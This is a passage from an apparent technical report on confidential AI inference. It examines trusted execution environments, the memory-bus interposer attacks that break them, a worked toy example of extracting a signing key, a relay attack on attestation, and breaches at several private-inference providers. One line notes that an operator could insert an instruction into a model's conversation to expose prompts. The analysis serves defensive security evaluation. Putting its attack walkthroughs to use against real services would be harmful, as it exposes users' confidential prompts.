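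Repeated releases during training are risky for a similar reason. Kanpak and colleagues cite an experiment in which, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker found 25.3% of the members by combining a participant's updates from many rounds, but only 0.18% from a single update.

Few services use differential privacy, mainly because it makes models less accurate. Even the estimated ε of 4.32 for Yıldırım and colleagues' method would allow an attack to find 75% of the members with a false-positive rate of 1%. Adding less noise would make the model more accurate but weaken this protection further. For a provider that wants an accurate model, the measures against overfitting that Jebreel and Sánchez tested are more attractive. These measures made the attack much less successful with little or no loss of accuracy, but unlike differential privacy, they offer no guarantee against a better attack.

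### Is it reasonable to exclude these attacks?

The usual exclusion makes sense as a division of labour. Jarin and Eshete distinguish what leaks during a computation, which MPC addresses, from what someone can infer from the result, which differential privacy addresses. Sharma and Chen likewise note that differential privacy is meant for cases where the users of the data and the model are untrusted. A provider can combine both kinds of protection, for example by training a model with differential privacy and then running it under FHE.

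Some disclosure is also the purpose of the service. *Gecko* (2026), a private-inference system, treats the class probabilities returned to the client as an intended disclosure and notes that ordinary queries may be enough to replicate any prediction service. Choosing an encryption scheme doesn't settle how much a cardiologist needs to know. If the model was trained only on public recordings, membership inference and inversion may not matter.

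But the division is not complete, because a provider that switches to FHE can no longer check its customers' queries for these attacks. It should at least limit queries and return labels instead of scores where labels are enough.

The exclusion misleads people who take "private" to cover the training records. Suppose a hospital tells its patients that an encrypted service will keep their recordings private while it trains and runs a model. That may be true with respect to the cloud operator, but a paying customer of the finished model could still find out whose recordings it was trained on. To promise patients more, the hospital would need a differential privacy guarantee with a stated ε that covers all of a patient's recordings and every release of the model, and would have to say whom it trusts to add the noise.

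## What does protected hardware guarantee against its own operator?

Protected hardware can keep a prompt secret from an operator who controls all the other software on the machine, provided that the chip, its firmware and the program inside are sound and the client checks the attestation properly. The protection is much weaker against an operator who can open the machine. Since 2025, researchers have broken the leading server TEEs with equipment that costs less than $1,000, and chip makers do not promise to protect against such attacks. In two breaches that became public in November 2026, the attackers used ordinary software flaws and needed no special equipment.

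### Why private chat services use TEEs

Suppose the patient pastes a cardiologist's letter into a chat service and asks what it means. On an ordinary server the letter sits in memory as readable text. The provider may promise "zero data retention", a policy of not routinely storing prompts and answers, but the patient cannot check whether it keeps that promise.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes how researchers at the security company Dragos tested whether people were reading prompts sent to AI services. Over several months, they sent about two million prompts to popular services, each containing its own web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If somebody used a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak.

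OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, then removed three of those providers. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

Homomorphic encryption (HE) would protect the letter even if the provider broke its promise, but it is too slow for a conversation. In their design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, judge HE not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), Biderman, Narayan and Ré found that other privacy techniques either make answers worse or run several orders of magnitude slower. NVIDIA's protected mode, by contrast, hardly slows a large model down.

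Few people use even this faster protection. TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to Miller (2026) in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

### One prompt through a protected machine

Details differ between services, but the letter typically goes through these steps:

1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of its software, including the boot process and the operating system.
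2. The patient's device and the machine agree on a temporary key.
3. The hardware signs an attestation report. The report contains the fingerprint and a field that the software can fill in, for example with its public key. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published one.
4. The device encrypts the letter and sends it. A reseller may pass it on without being able to read it.
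5. A program inside the TEE decrypts the letter and gives it to the model. If the model runs on a graphics processor with its own protected mode, the main processor encrypts the letter again before sending it there.
6. The machine encrypts the answer, and the patient's device decrypts it.

The key agreement in step 2 lets two parties create a shared secret over a line that others can watch. Suppose both use powers of 2 modulo 101. The device picks the secret number 7 and sends 2^7 = 128, which is 27 modulo 101. The machine picks 10 and sends 2^10 = 1024, which is 14. The device then computes 14^7 and the machine computes 27^10, and both get 6. An observer sees only 27 and 14, and with numbers of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work out the shared secret from the two values sent.

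Biderman and colleagues built a system of this kind for NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor. It also signs every message and adds a nonce to it, so an attacker cannot alter or replay messages. Message sizes and timing remain visible, as they do with homomorphic encryption.

### What the patient has to trust

The letter stays private only if all of these hold:

- The chip maker's signing keys are secret.
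- The firmware measures the software correctly and isolates it.
- Nobody tampers with the machine physically.
- The program inside has no flaw and does not copy the letter elsewhere.
- The published fingerprint belongs to code that somebody has examined.
- The attestation report comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

Firmware has failed before. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip. The flaw meant an attacker could load malicious microcode underneath AMD's TEE.

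A matching fingerprint shows that the machine runs a particular program, but not that the program is honest. To check that, someone has to read the source code, build it, and get the same fingerprint as the provider. *OpenPcc* (2026) finds the assurances of Google's Private AI Compute hard to verify because Google makes neither the source code nor the compiled program available for inspection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that without such an audit, the user has to trust the model's owner explicitly.

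### What the fingerprint can miss

WhatsApp uses AMD and NVIDIA TEEs for AI features such as message summaries, so that its owner, Meta, cannot read the messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them severe (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026).

In one case, the system loaded configuration files after the hardware had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that loads extra code at start-up, for instance to copy every message to another server, and the fingerprint would still have matched. In another, the hypervisor could supply a false list of the machine's hardware, including invented devices with permission to read protected memory.

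WhatsApp also accepted whatever patch level the firmware reported, so an attacker could pass off old, vulnerable firmware as new. The attestation report contained nothing specific to the connection, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once and stole its report and connection keys could have used them to run a fake server indefinitely.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits considers the issues mistakes in this system rather than defects of TEEs in general, but expects other developers to repeat them. That seems likely, because each mistake left the attestation looking valid.

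### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's memory sits on modules outside the processor, and a TEE encrypts whatever the processor sends there. An interposer is a small circuit board that an attacker places between a module and its slot to watch or disturb this traffic. Four recent attacks use one:

| Attack | Equipment | Memory type | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | under €50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
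| WireTap (2025) | up to $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| DDRop (2026) | under $200 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP are the chip makers' names for their TEEs, and DDR5 is the memory in current cloud servers. The price of Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, and the upper limit for WireTap comes from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents.

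In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that only observes memory traffic. They built their interposer from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron, although earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. The attack exploits this weakness, which also exposed the encrypted hospital databases.

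This can reveal a signing key. To sign an attestation report, the processor picks a secret number k and processes it a few bits at a time, looking up a prepared value for each group. Two-bit groups require four prepared values. Suppose the attacker has learned that the ciphertexts of these values are A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. If C, A and D then cross the memory bus in that order, k is 100011 in binary, or 35.

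In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy

s·k = h + r·d

Here h is the fingerprint of the signed message and d is the signing key. Suppose the calculation runs modulo 101, with h = 20, r = 3 and s = 28. The left side is 28·35 = 980, or 71 modulo 101. Subtracting 20 leaves 51, and dividing by 3 gives the key, 17.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a real Intel key from a fully updated machine after watching a single signing operation. With the key, they could sign any report and pass off an unprotected program as a protected one. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest processors.

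The attacker also has to modify the operating system so that the target data end up on the module with the interposer. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

DDRop also changes what the processor reads. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the interposer blocks a write to memory, so the old value stays there and still decrypts correctly. The attack exploits a missing guarantee of freshness, the same problem that lets a storage operator return yesterday's reading.

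On Intel TDX, the researchers blocked the writes that clear a new page table, which is the list of memory areas a virtual machine may use. The table therefore kept entries they had placed there beforehand, which gave their own virtual machine access to protected memory. They read a victim's data, but showed this only in TDX's default mode. They also overwrote the fingerprint that a virtual machine uses to prove how it started.

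### Physical access and the operator

AMD's reply to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), announces no countermeasures because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. Keysight notes that the threat models for this technology have always excluded physical attacks.

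That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud company but worries about intruders or a rogue administrator with only remote access. It is not reasonable for a service that tells users even the operator cannot read their data, because the operator owns the machine, controls its operating system, and can send a technician to open it.

The exclusion is easier to defend when two companies each hold one of these powers. If a chat provider rents its servers, the provider controls the software and the cloud company controls the building. A memory-bus attack needs control of both, so the patient relies on the two companies not to collude, much as with two MPC servers. A provider that runs the service in its own data centre has both powers.

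A well-guarded building does not protect a client that accepts a report from any genuine chip. An attacker can buy a server, extract its key at home, and use it to forge reports for a machine anywhere else. The client therefore has to check which chip signed the report and where that chip is.

After WireTap, Phala, a company that offers TEE-based inference, gave up SGX and moved to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's protected mode, describing DDR5 platforms as outside that attack's scope. TEE.fail then worked on DDR5, and Chuang and colleagues broke the protection of applications built with Phala's own development kit. Phala told users they did not need to do anything, and promoted "Proof-of-Cloud", a way to show that a machine is in a trustworthy data centre.

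Such proofs are hard to get from cloud companies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google Cloud's attestation contained no real endorsement by Google as operator for TDX or SEV-SNP machines. Proof-of-Cloud relies on outside witnesses instead. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a proof of which organization a machine belongs to. Meta has limited which processors WhatsApp trusts and publishes the identities of approved machines in external logs. These measures make it harder to use a key extracted at home, but the patient must still trust the organization that guards the approved machines.

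### Attestation from the wrong machine

An attacker may not need to forge a report if they can borrow a genuine one. In a relay attack, the attacker's machine answers the patient's device and forwards the request for attestation to a real TEE. The report is valid, but it describes a different machine from the one that receives the letter. (A diversion attack instead steers the connection to another attested machine, perhaps one that the attacker can open.)

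*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) examines services that attest during the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on a key. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to analyse seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and proved them all insecure. Some of these include a random number from the client, some include the server's public key, and some combine several such values.

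The attacker first needs the temporary private key that the TEE uses to identify itself in the connection. Suppose the attacker has it and intercepts the earlier key agreement. The patient's device has sent 27. The attacker picks the secret number 3 and replies with 2^3 = 8, so the device and the attacker now share the key 89. The attacker opens a second connection to the real TEE, forwards the device's random number, and receives a fresh report. The shared key on this second connection is 17.

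The report contains the right random number and the right public key, so the device accepts it and sends the letter encrypted under the key 89. The attacker reads the letter, encrypts it again under 17, and passes back the real answer, so the patient notices nothing. If the report had also contained a fingerprint of the shared key, the device would have found the fingerprint of 17 instead of 89.

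How serious this is depends on how easily an attacker can steal the temporary key. OffSeq's entry on the vulnerability, *CVE-2026-33697*, mentions physical access and side channels as ways to steal it. Sardar and colleagues add that the key might be guessable, since some AMD processors have returned poor random numbers while reporting success. *TEE Anchor*, however, treats including the server's certificate in the report as a robust defence. It also argues that physical theft of the key is infeasible if the machine is proven to belong to a trustworthy organization. But such proof would not stop theft through software.

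Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the handshake, when both sides can include a value derived from their final shared key. This makes sense even if the temporary key is hard to steal, because most services have to repeat the attestation later anyway. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another remedy, TLSLatch, which proves that the number the server contributes to the key agreement (the 14 in the example) originated inside the TEE and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds. Existing applications can use it without changes.

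By September 2026, three vendors had published advisories about flaws of this kind. One of them, Privasys, had switched to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues considered the implementations by Edgeless Systems and Meta still vulnerable. After the Trail of Bits audit, Meta had added a random number from the client to each attestation report. That prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, but it doesn't stop a relay attack, which uses a new one.

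### Phala, NEAR AI and Venice

Phala offers only TEE-based inference, yet it appears to be one of the three providers that OpenRouter removed after the Dragos test. OpenRouter has not named the providers, but Miller identifies Phala as one, and Phala's traffic from OpenRouter, previously about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, stopped on November 11.

The breached server ran in a bypass mode intended for developers. The attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. An open-source developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic. In June, Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) had disclosed another flaw, which let an attacker run a script on some customers' protected machines and possibly read decrypted secrets.

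NEAR AI, another provider of private inference, had the protection switched on, but the program inside it was faulty. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, the open-source software that ran the company's models. On November 8, the attacker could have watched requests being processed on one server, including confidential ones. The attacker downloaded account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEE.

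SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can run incoming data as code. Miller explains that the function should require an administrator's password, which NEAR AI had never set. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let the attacker reach the function from outside.

Attestation only shows which program is running, so it worked as designed throughout. Anyone could read the configuration, and a company called teemoon had reviewed every version since July. In August teemoon noted the missing password, but it missed the dangerous function and the flaw in the proxy. NEAR AI has fixed the SGLang flaw on all its servers and now applies the same scrutiny to the inference software as to the TEE around it.

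In the third case, a researcher reported a weakness that has no known victims. Venice resells access to models in TEEs and advertises end-to-end encryption. A customer's device encrypts the prompt for the TEE and includes a public key for encrypting the answer. But this key travels outside the end-to-end encryption, in a part of the request that Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider at Venice, or an intruder, could substitute a different key and read the answers.

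In the toy key agreement, this would be like the attacker replacing the device's 27 with their own 8. The TEE would encrypt the answer correctly, but the attacker could decrypt it and the device could not. The researcher, who goes by KTibow, adds that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, which would expose the prompts as well. Putting the key for the answer inside the encrypted and authenticated prompt would prevent the swap.

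Four volunteer reviews since March, including Miller's own, had missed the problem. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these three companies use, a 2025 review of a shared component called dstack. Public code therefore offers less assurance than it seems to, at least until professionals have audited it.

### What the providers promise

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, makes one of the strongest promises. In September 2026 it added TEEs to Model Vault, its service for business customers. One of its directors said no one, "including Cohere, the cloud provider or the cluster operator", can see customer data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Every answer comes with an attestation report, and Cohere plans to publish the complete serving software so that outsiders can check whether it logs or leaks data.

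Cohere's Model Vault runs on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP with NVIDIA GPUs. AMD excludes the physical attacks that a cloud provider could carry out, so Cohere's promise is broader than AMD's. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens once at startup or for every request.

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out principles for a system rather than a commitment to Anthropic's customers. It covers only inference and leaves out training, insecure backups of the model and links between graphics processors. The system also requires the cloud provider to guarantee that the hardware's signing key has not leaked. TEE.fail, published four months later, showed how an operator could extract such a key.

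In a November statement that Miller cites, OpenAI said it is testing private inference. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* also announces "Private Safety Processing", which is meant to strengthen safeguards against misuse while customers keep control of their information. These goals can conflict. If a safety check passes suspicious conversations to staff, the promise of privacy has an exception, and users need to know what triggers it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

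Apple, Google and Meta already run private inference services, but *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* warns that none of these services gives the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption. Users still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems, among others.

### TEEs compared with HE

| | TEE | HE in its standard form |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the data | the program inside, and anyone who breaks it, the firmware or the chip | only the holder of the secret key |
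| Assurance of a correct result | attestation ties the result to a known program | none without a separate proof |
| Speed with an 8-billion-parameter model | less than 7% slower in NVIDIA's protected mode | 43 seconds to the first word with Cerium |

Under HE, the attackers in the 2025 and 2026 incidents could not have read the data directly. An interposer on the server's memory would record only ciphertexts, which nobody at the server can decrypt. An attacker who took over the inference software, as at NEAR AI, could still falsify results and try a reaction attack on the key, but could not simply read the prompts.

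A standard homomorphic encryption service gives no sign when its operator switches to a cheaper model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can reveal the switch through attestation, as long as the operator cannot forge or relay the report. An operator willing to attach an interposer can defeat both the TEE's secrecy and its attestation.

A patient using a heartbeat classifier can avoid this risk with HE or MPC. For a conversation with a large language model, the practical alternative to a TEE is usually an ordinary server, where the operator can read the letter without special equipment. A TEE is clearly better than that, especially if a separate company guards the machines and the patient's software checks a fresh report for every connection.
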